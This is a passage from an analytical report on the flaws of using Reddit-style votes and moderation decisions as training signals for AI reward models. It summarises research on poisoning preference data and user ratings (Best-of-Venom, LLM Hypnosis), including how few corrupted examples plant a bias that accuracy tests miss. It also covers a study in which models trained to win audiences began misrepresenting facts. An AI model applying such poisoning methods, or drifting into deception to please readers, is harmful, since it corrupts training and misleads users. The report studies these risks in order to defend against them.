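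For *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025), one researcher checked posts and comments against the rules of Reddit and the relevant subreddits. The sample included 48 removed items from throwaway accounts, which people create for temporary use, and 48 from ordinary accounts. All 96 had broken a rule. That suggests the removals were justified, but moderators could still be more lenient towards one group by leaving up more of its rule-breaking items. The researcher also checked 48 kept items from each group, but samples this small can reveal only large differences. If 6% of kept items broke a rule, as Park and colleagues estimated for Reddit comments, a sample of 48 would include about three violations.

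### Race and dialect

Objections to racism, like political opinions, can be mistaken for rule-breaking. In a review of earlier research, Gilbert describes automatic "civility" filters that removed posts calling out racism but left the racist posts up. Black women who spoke out against racism and sexism could be suspended or put in "Facebook jail". A model trained on those decisions might learn to treat talking about racism as worse than being racist. Votes don't necessarily help, because they can promote the dominant view and push marginalised users further aside.

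A similar error can arise when moderators misunderstand a dialect. Suppose people post 10,000 comments in each of two dialects, and 200 in each set are insults. Moderators catch half the insults in both. They also remove 49 harmless comments in the dialect they speak and 196 in the one they don't, because they mistake friendly teasing for abuse. The moderators' own dialect has 149 removals and the other has 296, although both contain the same number of insults.

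A classifier trained on these labels would learn that the second dialect roughly doubles the odds of removal. A reward model could learn the same association from pairs of removed and kept comments, and then give an answer a lower reward just for its dialect. Adding more decisions by the same moderators would only make the association more certain. People who know the dialect would have to review some of the comments to find the mistakes.

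### How far members and moderators agree

Even moderators who treat every group fairly may make different decisions than their members would. To measure this, Koshy and colleagues approached the moderators of 20 large subreddits, but only those of r/ChangeMyView agreed to all the study's procedures. These moderators had already tried to stay in line with their members, so moderators and members may well agree less in other subreddits.

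The researchers invited 8,376 people who commented there and received 798 complete responses. Those invited were very active, with a median of 131 Reddit comments in the previous month, though those who responded were somewhat less active. Participants read comments that users had reported, said whether they would remove them, and predicted what the moderators would do.

Members generally supported the rules, giving them average ratings between 3.5 and 4.5 out of 5. They agreed much less with how moderators applied them. The correlation between members' opinions and moderators' decisions ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the rule. It was lowest for the rule that direct replies to a post must challenge the poster's view. Members expected moderators to remove 39% of the comments reported under that rule, but moderators had removed 80%.

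Reported comments are a hard test, since at least one person thought each comment was fine to post and another objected. Agreement across all comments would presumably be higher. The members also disagreed with each other on 30% of the comments, so moderators had no single community opinion to follow.

Four of the moderators judged a smaller set of 134 comments, most of which they hadn't handled before. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 14% of them, compared with 28% for pairs of members. But the moderators' answers differed from the site's decisions 26% of the time, only slightly less often than the members' answers (30%). The set was chosen to include unusual cases, and four moderators can't represent all 19. Still, the label "removed by r/ChangeMyView" may depend considerably on which moderator made the decision.

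*Venire* cites a study of another discussion subreddit in which moderators disagreed on 23% of comments. It proposes training a model to predict disagreement and sending the cases where it is likely to a panel. In a simulation with a large dataset of toxicity ratings, sending a third of cases to panels gave nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. With ratings based on an r/ChangeMyView rule, 60% of cases had to go to panels to achieve this. A developer could use a similar method to decide which removals need a second opinion before training on them.

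Public moderation logs show some of these disagreements directly. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions over five years in 24 subreddits, most of them political or controversial. About 13.5% of the actions belonged to cases where at least two moderators, human or automatic, made conflicting decisions. This probably underestimates disagreement, because a dispute appears in the log only if a second moderator acts on the case.

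In many disputes, a bot removed a comment and a person restored it. When two people disagreed, the moderator who reversed the decision had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues treat the final action as the correct label, which seems sensible where a person has corrected a word filter. Where two people disagreed, the final action may show only that the more senior moderator prevailed. Keeping the whole sequence of actions would let a developer give contested cases less weight.

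Members' public comments about their moderators are mostly neutral or critical. Weld, Leibmann and colleagues used a language model to classify 1.89 million posts and comments, and found that 40% were negative and 9% positive. The classifier was right only 72% of the time on a test set, and dissatisfied members may be more likely to write about moderators than satisfied ones. So the figures are a better measure of public criticism than of how many members disagree with removals.

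### The case for trusting moderators

Moderators may disagree with members because moderators know more about the community. *The Federalists of the Internet?* defends local moderation partly because moderators have "experience with their members' sense of what is off topic". A moderator of r/ChangeMyView would recognise that a polite reply that only agrees with the original post defeats the purpose of the subreddit, while an outside annotator might see nothing wrong with it.

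The members' survey offers some support for this argument. When participants saw the rules and reread the same comments, they found violations more often, and for most rules their rate moved closer to the moderators' removal rate. But their judgments of individual comments didn't match the moderators' decisions much better, so unfamiliarity with the rules explains only part of the disagreement. More active members also supported the rules more strongly. Koshy and colleagues note that moderators of a fast-growing subreddit may reasonably put long-standing members' needs ahead of newcomers'.

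Strict enforcement can also be popular. In news communities that removed at most 1% of their content, 48% of the discussion of moderators was negative, compared with 39% in those that removed 2% to 3%. Other communities showed the opposite pattern, with the negative share rising from 26% to 33%. Weld and colleagues adjusted for factors such as community size, but these differences don't prove that removals changed members' opinions. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a University of Florida study that found removals can reduce later rule-breaking and improve the quality of what people post.

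r/AskHistorians remains the clearest case for letting moderators overrule the majority, since a model trained to match its members' votes from the lightly moderated early years could have learned to prefer popular myths to accurate history.

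## How do visibility, imitation and organised campaigns distort the record?

A vote count can misrepresent a community even when every member votes honestly. Members can vote only on what they see, and they usually see how others have voted, which can influence them. Other distortions are deliberate, as when members of one subreddit vote en masse on a thread in another. A preference dataset stores the result as two texts and a label, whatever the cause.

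### Early luck and position

Most sites put high-scoring items near the top of the page, where more people see them and can vote for them. An item that happens to get a few early votes therefore has more chances to get others.

Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, compared articles that started on different pages of Hacker News, a site where people share and vote on links about programming and technology. An article enters the site's main ranking once its score passes a minimum. Stoddard selected articles that entered with exactly 3 upvotes within half an hour of submission, so the page they started on depended mainly on how other articles were doing at that moment. Those that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

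This feedback makes popularity partly random. In the MusicLab experiment of 2006, which Stoddard uses as a benchmark, visitors to a website could download songs by unknown artists. The researchers assigned most visitors to one of eight "worlds", each with its own chart and download counts. A ninth group saw the songs in random order without any counts, which measured how much people liked each song independently. Better songs did better on average, but a hit in one world could go almost unnoticed in another. Only the very best and worst songs had fairly predictable results.

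Popularity may be more reliable on real sites. Stoddard estimated the score each article would have received if equal numbers of people had seen it, and compared this with the actual score. The correlation was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 on five large subreddits. But these figures cover only articles that got some attention. Of the about 5,000 articles that appeared on Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 reached the main ranking. Stoddard also cites research on Reddit which found that more than half of popular images had failed a few times before succeeding. In a dataset, each failed submission would look like evidence that nobody liked the image.

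### What a single vote can do

Visibility and imitation normally work together, because a high score moves an item up the page and shows readers that others liked it. In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published an experiment on imitation, run on an unnamed news site. They randomly gave new comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The site sorted comments by time, so the extra vote changed the score readers saw without moving the comment.

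According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The next person to see a comment with the added upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. These comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. The added downvote attracted more downvotes but even more upvotes, apparently from readers who wanted to correct it. Its net effect was slightly positive and not statistically significant, according to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*.

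Imitation also depended on the subject. It appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that the researchers attributed at least part of the effect of the added votes to people changing their opinions. The votes also drew attention and led to more voting. A visible upvote could therefore have brought in people who would have liked the comment anyway, but the researchers found little sign that a different kind of person was voting.

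On Reddit, votes also affect where posts and comments appear. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) used a program to add random votes to them between September 2013 and January 2014. The program recorded the scores four days after each vote, and the researchers subtracted the votes it had added.

| Items | How the site ordered them | Average final score after one upvote | Average final score after one downvote |
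|---|---|---|---|
| 101,281 comments on the unnamed news site | By time | 25% higher | No significant change |
| 93,019 Reddit posts | By score and age | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| 96,486 Reddit comments | By votes, among replies to the same post or comment | No significant change | 37% lower |

Posts with the added upvote were also 24.6% more likely to reach a score of at least 2,000. For comments, the downvote mattered much more. Glenski and Weninger suggest that one downvote could hide a comment in a large thread, where Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default. Readers can't correct an unfair downvote on a comment they never see, which may be why Reddit's readers didn't correct downvotes as the news site's readers did. The effect on comments weakened when the program waited longer before voting, but for posts a delay of up to an hour made little difference.

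The 37% figure is somewhat uncertain. Each comment was equally likely to get an upvote, a downvote or nothing, yet the three groups contain 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Chance can't plausibly explain differences that large. If comments dropped out at different rates, the groups may have differed in more than the added vote. The paper's introduction also gives a total of 128,316 comments, but the three groups add up to 96,486.

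People don't always follow the first opinion they encounter. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* tested this among reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The researchers influenced whether a favourable or an unfavourable reviewer opened the discussion of a paper, and found no significant difference in acceptance rates. These reviewers had scored the paper before the discussion, while a Reddit reader usually sees the vote score before forming a view.

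In *GuessTheKarma* (2018), an online game, players compared pairs of images from Reddit without seeing their scores. The scores predicted these independent judgments rather poorly unless the gap between the two scores was large. When one image was in its subreddit's top 5% and the other in the bottom half, players preferred the higher-scoring one almost 90% of the time. This gives some support to filters that keep only pairs with a large score difference, at least for images. Active members of a subreddit did no better than people who didn't use Reddit, so knowing the community didn't seem to help.

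### What a timestamp rule corrects

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) keeps a pair of comments only if the later one scored higher, so the higher score can't come from being posted earlier. But the later comment may still have had more exposure. A comment posted at 4 p.m. may be near the top of the thread when evening readers arrive, while one from noon is already too far down for them to see.

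Suppose two equally good comments would each end with 16 points, but somebody downvotes the earlier one as soon as it appears. If that lowers its final score by 37%, it ends with 10 points. The later comment then has the higher score, so the pair passes the timestamp rule. If somebody had downvoted the later comment instead, the rule would have excluded the pair. When two comments are equally good, the rule keeps only pairs in which the later one scored higher by luck.

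The author's reputation can also affect votes. On Stack Exchange, each answer shows its current vote count and its author's reputation score and badges. The influence of these signals is hard to measure because good answers tend to rise to the top and experienced members tend to write good answers. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) used instrumental variables to separate the influence of these signals from that of answer quality. An instrument for position, for example, is something that changes where an answer appears but can affect its votes only through that change.

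Compared with Dev and colleagues' instrumental-variable estimates, ordinary regression understated the effect of an author's gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, and the effect of an answer's initial position by a factor of up to 1.9. It overstated the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, so some of what looks like imitation may come from the answer's position or quality. The estimates depend on the instruments being valid, which the data can only partly confirm. The size of each effect also varied between communities, so one correction wouldn't suit every site.

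According to Stanford, it is unclear whether seeing a high score shifts readers' preferences temporarily or permanently. If the shift lasts, the vote expresses what the reader now prefers, although the site's design helped produce that preference.

### Raids between subreddits

Brigading is organised voting or reporting, often by people from outside the community. Votes on Reddit are anonymous, so the best measurements there are of comments. In *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018) examined 1.8 billion comments from January 2014 to April 2017. They found 137,113 links from a post in one subreddit to a post in another. In one example, a member of r/conspiracy invited others to "look at all the brainwashed idiots" in a thread on r/Documentaries, and several went there to post angry comments.

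The researchers checked whether a link had sent people to a thread by comparing that thread with another posted in the same subreddit at about the same time. Even without a link, comments by members of the linking subreddit normally grew by a factor of 1.6 over the period measured, so the researchers counted only growth above that rate as a mobilisation. They found 22,075 mobilisations, 1,809 of which began with a hostile post. The 1,809 figure is approximate because the classifier that identified hostile posts was right only 80% of the time.

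Fewer than 1% of the linking communities started 74% of these raids. The targets usually discussed similar subjects from a different point of view. Moderators removed 20.5% of comments in raided threads, compared with 0.8% in matched threads. Threads that received visitors through a neutral link had no significant increase in removals.

Raids also made the attackers more active in the target subreddit over the next 30 days, and made the members who had defended it less active. If voting follows the same pattern, a raid could affect scores in threads that nobody attacked.

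None of these figures measures voting. Many people who follow a hostile link may downvote without commenting, and a group can organise without posting a link on Reddit. The 1,809 hostile campaigns are therefore only those that showed up in comments, and the number of vote brigades could be much higher. Datta and Adar (2018), in *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit*, instead inferred conflicts between subreddits from how communities reward and sanction individual users. They found that the focus of these conflicts shifts over time, so a fixed list of hostile subreddits would soon be out of date.

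### Bought votes and mass reports

People who join a raid usually have an opinion about the thread, but bought votes don't reflect anyone's opinion. Sellers can offer upvotes for a post or stars on GitHub, where programmers share code and star projects they like or want to find again. If a dataset used stars to measure quality, a project with 300 genuine stars and 500 bought ones would rank above a project with 600 genuine stars. Bought votes can also attract genuine ones by making an item more visible, as the single random upvotes did for Reddit posts.

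Fake votes can be hard to detect. In Glenski and Weninger's experiment, automated accounts cast about 129,000 votes on Reddit in five months. The researchers checked periodically and found no sign that Reddit had blocked the accounts or ignored their votes. However, the experiment is more than a decade old, and its votes were random, whereas someone buying votes wants many for the same item.

During the experiment, Reddit showed slightly false totals of upvotes and downvotes to hinder spammers, but assured the researchers that the difference between the totals was accurate. In July 2014 it stopped showing the totals. From then on, according to Glenski and Weninger, the displayed scores were only semi-accurate, though administrators said the rankings were correct. A dataset built from displayed scores may therefore record the wrong winner when two comments have close scores.

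Other sites, including Stack Overflow and Community Notes, restrict who can vote or rate. These rules make fake votes harder to cast, but they also exclude honest newcomers.

Mass reporting needs fewer people than vote manipulation because so few readers report anything. Crawford and Gillespie recount 2012 accusations that a conservative group called Truth4Time was coordinating its members to flag pro-gay groups on Facebook. One of its administrators replied that the group had formed because pro-gay activists were flagging its members' posts. A campaign can also recruit people who haven't formed a view, like the interviewee who said he might flag posts for a friend without reading them.

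When an organised reporting campaign gets a post removed, both the removal and the reports become misleading data. The reports count as correct because the site upheld them, so anyone who later judged the reporters by their success rate would conclude that they were reliable. The scale of such campaigns is difficult to measure from outside because usually only moderators or staff see the reports.

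### Fifteen downvotes

Suppose an early comment in a thread has 20 points and a later one has 12, so the timestamp rule produces no pair. Then 15 people from another subreddit downvote the early comment, which falls to 5 points.

Each check counts the raid's votes as evidence of a clear preference. The later comment now has the higher score, so the rule accepts the pair. The ratio of the scores is 12/5, or 2.4, so a filter that requires a ratio of at least 2 also accepts it. Both scores are above SHP's minimum of 2. The vote-based formula from *VPO* would give the later comment a label of 13/19, or about 0.68, slightly more than the enzyme comment got in the raspberry pair.

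A larger raid could have less effect on the data, because 19 downvotes would leave the early comment with 1 point and SHP would exclude it. LitBench's minimum of 10 upvotes would exclude the comment only if the dataset's builder applied it to the net score, since downvotes don't reduce the number of upvotes.

One raided comment can also corrupt several preference pairs. If eight later comments have at least 10 points each, the raided comment loses to all of them by a ratio of 2 or more, and the model then trains on the same unfairly rejected text eight times.

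### How much corrupted data changes a model

Scattered raids mostly add noise because they push in different directions, but a deliberate attacker can make all the false preference pairs favour the same thing. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested how many such pairs it takes to have an effect. The pairs they added to SHP and Anthropic's helpfulness data favoured replies that mentioned a chosen company, organisation or group, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a positive or negative way.

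| | SHP | Anthropic's data |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted pairs added | 3,500 (1%) | 2,000 (4.6%) |
| Clean reward model prefers the planted reply to the original favourite | 65% | 22% |
| Corrupted reward model prefers the planted reply | 90% | 88% |
| Accuracy on ordinary pairs, clean model | 72.6% | 71.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary pairs, corrupted model | 72.7% | 71.8% |

The last two rows are the most worrying for a developer. A standard accuracy test would give no hint that anything was wrong.

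The researchers then trained a language model with 11 billion parameters for three rounds. In each round it wrote 32 responses to every prompt and learned from the one the reward model scored highest. They counted an attack as successful if the intended mentions became more frequent and appeared in at least 10% of responses by the end, and 18 of 24 attacks met that standard. Positive mentions were easier to produce than negative ones. In ten of the twelve positive cases, the model eventually made the intended mention in at least 95% of its responses, even when the mention was irrelevant to the question. Anyone using such a model would notice quickly, though a subtler attack might escape attention.

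The attack that Baumgärtner and colleagues studied is stronger than a vote brigade. They assumed that the attacker could add complete, labelled texts, and they used these to train both the language model and the reward model. Brigaders can only choose among comments that people have posted, unless they also write some themselves. With a limit of five pairs per post, 3,500 corrupted pairs would have to come from at least 700 posts, and all would have to favour the same message. Kumar and colleagues found 1,809 raids across all of Reddit in more than three years, with many different aims. Ordinary conflicts between subreddits are therefore unlikely to have this effect by accident, but a patient group with a single aim might.

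Using separate sources for the two models may offer some protection. When the researchers used a clean reward model to rank the corrupted language model's responses, it seldom selected one with the planted message until most of the responses contained it. They did not continue training with the clean reward model, so the test doesn't show how well this defence would work over several rounds.

Chatbots that learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be manipulated in a different way. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a single user who could write prompts and rate the model's answers but couldn't directly alter the answers or the training data. In most tests, this user supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. The models had 7 billion parameters, and most of the training used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from ratings of single responses.

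Training raised the rate at which the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in multiple-choice questions from 5% to as much as 65%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Adding honest ratings helped little. With 100 bad examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The number of bad examples seemed to matter more than their share, so a larger dataset isn't necessarily safer.

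The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For the invented animal and the false news, the model kept giving its original answers in tests with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were bad. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them bad, it produced the false content in 16% of answers. The exception was insecure code, which appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions after only 200 bad examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new claim.

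The paper describes its results with DPO as comparable, but they are far lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. Its experiments also didn't include the safeguards that commercial developers may use.

A rating on a private chatbot answer usually comes from one person, so there are no other votes to offset a false one. On Reddit, other readers' votes can outweigh a false vote, though this protects busy threads better than quiet ones. A single hostile voter can't reverse the ranking of two comments with scores of 340 and 166, but could easily do so if the scores were 3 and 2.

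### Defences and the honest votes they cost

**Exposure weighting.** If a site published how many people saw each comment, a developer could compare rates instead of totals. A comment with 40 upvotes from 1,000 readers has a rate of 4%, and one with 12 upvotes from 200 readers has a rate of 6%. Sites rarely publish these numbers, so Stoddard estimated exposure by recording votes and positions every ten minutes. In its simplest form, the model is:

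expected votes in an interval = exp(position effect + article quality)

One model estimates the effect of position by comparing the votes an article gets in different positions, and attributes the remaining differences in votes to quality. The full version also adjusts for the article's age and current score. A version fitted to the eight MusicLab worlds accurately predicted relative downloads in the ninth group, but underestimated the totals.

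This method helps good comments that started badly, including those with minority views, but only if enough people saw them. It also makes comments with fewer views easier to manipulate. Ten organised upvotes would raise the first comment's rate from 4% to 5%, but the second's from 6% to 11%.

**Vote timing.** A developer who has scores recorded over time could use those from just before a hostile link appeared. In the example above, the early comment would still have 20 points, and there would be no preference pair. SHP's data alone doesn't allow this, because it records when people posted comments but not when they voted. Dev and colleagues also propose that sites hide scores until people have voted, but note that the effects need more research.

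Ignoring the votes of everyone who arrives through a link would lose useful data. Kumar and colleagues found 20,266 neutral mobilisations, about 11 for every hostile one, so most of the discarded votes would probably come from people who followed an ordinary recommendation. A small community may depend on such visitors for an outside opinion.

**Account reputation.** A site can give less weight to reports and votes from people who have been unreliable in the past. Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals*, simulated this for reports of false news. Suppose 20% of stories are false, and a site assumes that every user judges correctly 60% of the time. Each report then multiplies the odds that a story is false by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If ten people see a true story and all report it, the odds that it is false rise from 0.25 to about 14.4,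 a probability of 94%. If the site has learned that these ten people are right only 10% of the time, each report divides the odds by nine, and the ten reports together become evidence that the story is true.

Tschiatschek and colleagues' algorithm learned each user's accuracy by sending five stories per round to an expert. It remained effective when most users were hostile, while a method that treated all users as equally reliable got worse as the share of honest users fell. But the simulated spammers were wrong 90% of the time on every subject, whereas real campaigners could report ordinary spam correctly for months and lie only about their target. The researchers also cite a study of LinkedIn in which only a few users were consistently good at spotting fake accounts, so there may be few reliable reporters to learn from.

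The algorithm disadvantages anyone who honestly disagrees with the expert, because it can't distinguish them from a spammer. Weighting people by their activity has a similar problem. Attackers in Kumar and colleagues' data were less active in their own subreddit than comparable members, but so were the people who defended the target. Giving occasional members less weight would therefore reduce the influence of both groups. It would also require records of individual votes, which Reddit doesn't publish.

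**Limits per thread.** With a limit of five pairs per post, the raided comment that lost to eight others could corrupt at most five pairs, or only one under the one-pair limit used by Askell and colleagues. The SteamSHP developers tested their limit together with a ratio filter and for a different purpose, so there is little direct evidence of how well it resists manipulation. The limit is easy to apply and needs no information about voters, but groups whose discussions are concentrated in a few threads lose the most data. If members of a small religious minority hold two long threads a year in a large subreddit, a limit of five leaves ten pairs a year, however many members voted.

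**Robust losses.** Training can also assume that some labels are wrong. If P is the predicted chance that the labelled winner is preferred, and ε is the assumed share of wrong labels, the penalty for a pair is:

penalty = −(1 − ε) × ln P − ε × ln(1 − P)

When ε is 0.3, the penalty is smallest at a P of 0.7, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.85. A corrupted pair therefore can't keep pushing two responses further apart, as it can with ordinary DPO. A method of this kind beat ordinary DPO in experiments by Cho and colleagues, but they tested it on the normal noise in Reddit votes, not on an organised campaign.

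The formula assumes that errors are random. If 20% of the labels on a topic are wrong in random directions, the correct labels still outweigh them, but if a campaign has reversed 60%, the model learns the campaign's preference, only less strongly. The method also can't distinguish mistakes from minority opinions. If 20% of the pairs come from threads in which an unusual preference won, they have the same effect on training as 20% wrong labels.

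**Dropping contested threads.** A developer could leave out any thread that seems to have been raided. Kumar and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a link would send people to another subreddit (a mobilisation), and it reached an AUROC of 0.76. The model is useful for warning moderators, but using it as a filter would wrongly exclude many threads. Dropping every linked thread would be simpler, but would lose about 75 other threads for each one raided. Even with perfect identification of mobilisations, dropping all their target threads without separating hostile mobilisations from neutral ones would lose about 11 other threads for each one raided.

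The losses would also be uneven, because raids tend to happen between communities that discuss the same subject and disagree about it. The remaining data would contain fewer of those arguments. And if hostile attention is enough to exclude a thread, a group could keep a minority's opinions out of the training data by starting a fight there, without having to win the vote.

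## What happens to models trained on these signals?

Honest voters sometimes reward jokes, flattery or confident mistakes, so a model trained on their votes could behave badly even if the developer filtered out every raid and bought vote. Developers can check for this by training a model on the votes and testing it on qualities nobody voted on directly, such as truthfulness.

### Training chatbots on karma

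*KARMA* did this with about 400,000 Reddit comments on 80,000 posts from 14,000 communities. It aimed to teach models to recognise when a joke, sympathy or a formal tone is appropriate. It labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to.

A reply therefore needs 400 points if its parent comment has 1,000, but only 4 if its parent has 10. Reddit gives every new comment one point, so a reply that nobody voted on counts as rewarding if its parent has 2 points or fewer. If the rule also applies to negative scores, a reply with −3 points counts as rewarding when its parent has −10, because 40% of −10 is −4.

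A LLaMA model with a billion parameters was trained to predict a comment's label from the post, the parent comment, some neighbouring replies and the comment. Its input did not include the subreddit, the time or the author. On comments held back for testing, its accuracy was 71% and its AUROC was 0.75.

The researchers then used this reward model to train six language models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. One version answered prompts from UltraChat, a collection of clean chatbot conversations, and the other replied to Reddit conversations. Both versions wrote their own replies, and the same reward model scored them, so the versions differed only in the conversations they were answering.

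Each cell in the table gives the scores before training, after training on clean chat, and after training on Reddit conversations. Higher scores are better for humour and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but lower scores are better for toxicity.

| Model | Humour | Toxicity | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 0.498 / 0.514 / 0.527 | 0.058 / 0.041 / 0.070 | −23.3 / −34.6 / −31.1 |
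| Falcon-7B | 0.512 / 0.528 / 0.535 | 0.068 / 0.038 / 0.078 | −21.6 / −35.1 / −38.4 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.509 / 0.512 / 0.516 | 0.069 / 0.070 / 0.093 | −23.0 / −36.2 / −31.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.489 / 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.095 / 0.061 / 0.028 | −17.5 / −19.4 / −5.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.500 / 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.071 / 0.053 / 0.037 | −23.2 / −37.4 / −5.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.499 / 0.510 / 0.515 | 0.078 / 0.039 / 0.057 | −26.8 / −34.9 / −21.0 |

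The humour scores rose for every model, and the researchers report that the gains are statistically significant. But the models only had to judge whether a short text was a joke, and guessing gets about half the answers right. The best model went from 51% to 53.5%, which is still close to chance. The test also doesn't measure whether a model makes jokes at the right time.

Toxicity fell in five of the six models after training on clean chat and hardly changed in LLaMA-8B. After training on Reddit conversations, toxicity rose in the Falcon and LLaMA models and fell in the Pythia models. So the Reddit conversations may have made some of the models more abusive, but the reward model alone did not.

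Scores for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them, changed substantially in only two models. Falcon-1B's score fell from 0.482 to 0.383 with clean chat and to 0.182 with Reddit conversations, and Falcon-7B's scores were similar. The Pythia models scored almost zero throughout. The paper describes a "large increase" for LLaMA-8B after training on clean chat, but the score in its table rose only from 0.998 to 1.011.

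*KARMA* also reports less stereotyping. The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and to a version that contradicts the stereotype, and the paper treats lower scores as better. Five of the six models already had negative scores, which apparently means they favoured the contradicting version. Training on clean chat lowered their scores further, in one case from −0.19 to −2.07. If zero means no preference, these models moved away from neutrality. The researchers note that training did not reduce racial bias, and they suspect that the reward model introduced some.

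### Did karma make the models less truthful?

According to the paper's abstract, training reduced factuality "across all conditions", but the tables don't fully support this. All six models scored lower on TruthfulQA after training on clean chat, but the three Pythia models scored higher after training on Reddit conversations.

Those improvements look odd, though. Pythia-70M and Pythia-1B ended with TruthfulQA scores of −5.435 and −5.436, although one model is about 14 times the size of the other and they started almost 6 points apart. They also ended with identical scores for stereotyping (−0.321) and sycophancy (0.003). Both models may have collapsed into producing much the same output, or the tables may contain a mistake. Either explanation is more plausible than training on Reddit data making two small models much more truthful.

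The decline is more consistent in the models trained on clean chat. Because these models never saw Reddit conversations, the researchers conclude that karma itself rewards something at odds with accuracy. To check whether the models had simply forgotten facts during training, they tested them with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Scores fell only slightly, for example from 65.3% to 64.3% for Falcon-7B. The Pythia models had scored no better than guessing before the training, so their results are weak evidence about forgetting.

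The experiment didn't include another reward model for comparison, so any reinforcement learning with a small, imperfect reward model may have lowered the TruthfulQA scores by as much. The scores also appear to be log probabilities. If so, a model that became less certain of every answer, true or false, could also score worse. The experiment gives some reason to suspect that training on karma lowered the scores, particularly since voters in the studies covered earlier rewarded confident wording and historical myths, but it doesn't isolate the cause.

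### Why a better predictor gave a worse reward

A second reward model included the subreddit's name and the date and time of posting in its input. It predicted karma better than the first, with an AUROC of 0.772 instead of 0.750, but training Falcon-1B with it gave worse results.

| Falcon-1B | Before training | Reward model without subreddit and time | Reward model with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (higher is better) | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 |
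| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 |

Their explanation is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easy clue that works on its training data instead of learning what it was supposed to. For example, suppose two subreddits are equally large, and 70% of comments are rewarding in one and 30% in the other. A reward model that used only the subreddit's name would have an AUROC of 0.70, almost as high as the real model's. But it would give every possible reply in a conversation the same reward, so a language model could learn nothing from it about how to write.

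The real reward model did use the text of the replies, but it could rely on that text less because its reward also depended on the subreddit and the hour. A language model can change its wording but not the subreddit or the hour, so only the part of the reward that depends on wording is useful for training. Ordinary chatbot conversations have no subreddit, which may make the rewards even less reliable there.

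Only one case clearly supports this. For Pythia-1B, the only other model tested, humour hardly changed and sycophancy was slightly lower with the second reward model. Its toxicity score was −0.018, which is hard to interpret because all the other scores on that test are above zero. Regardless of these results, a developer who chooses between reward models by how well they predict votes may choose the one that has learned more about Reddit and less about what makes a reply good. Comparing predictions within a single thread would be a fairer test, because every comment would come from the same subreddit.

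### What models learn from pleasing an audience

Reddit's voters reward many things at once, so it is hard to tell why a model trained on their votes changed. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a simpler case where the only goal was to win over an audience. They used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles.

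For each task, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. Each reader was GPT-4o-mini prompted with a different biography. The model then trained on the version most readers preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the readers' comments on both versions. The models were instructed to stay truthful, but the readers saw only the two messages, not the product description or article behind them.

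The trained models became somewhat more persuasive. With the second method, simulated readers preferred the trained Qwen's social media posts to the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons, and the trained Llama's sales pitches in 55.9%. El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated readers therefore seem to have been a fair guide to real customers' preferences, at least for this task.

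The models also misled their readers more often. A trained model advertised a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description did not mention a material. Given an article that reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, a trained model put the toll at 80. El and Zou had GPT-4o check all the messages for such problems. Its judgments mostly matched theirs on a sample of 100, although it missed some encouragement of harmful behaviour.

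The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after training with the second method. The last column gives the average relative change across both models and both training methods when the experiment was repeated with simulated readers who had demographic profiles instead of biographies.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama | Relative change with the other readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% to 1.3% | 2.3% to 2.6% | +18% |
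| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% to 29.9% | 23.0% to 25.0% | +19% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% to 7.2% | 5.1% to 6.4% | No change |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% to 1.9% | 1.0% to 1.4% | −6% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% to 4.8% | 7.8% to 5.5% | +9% |

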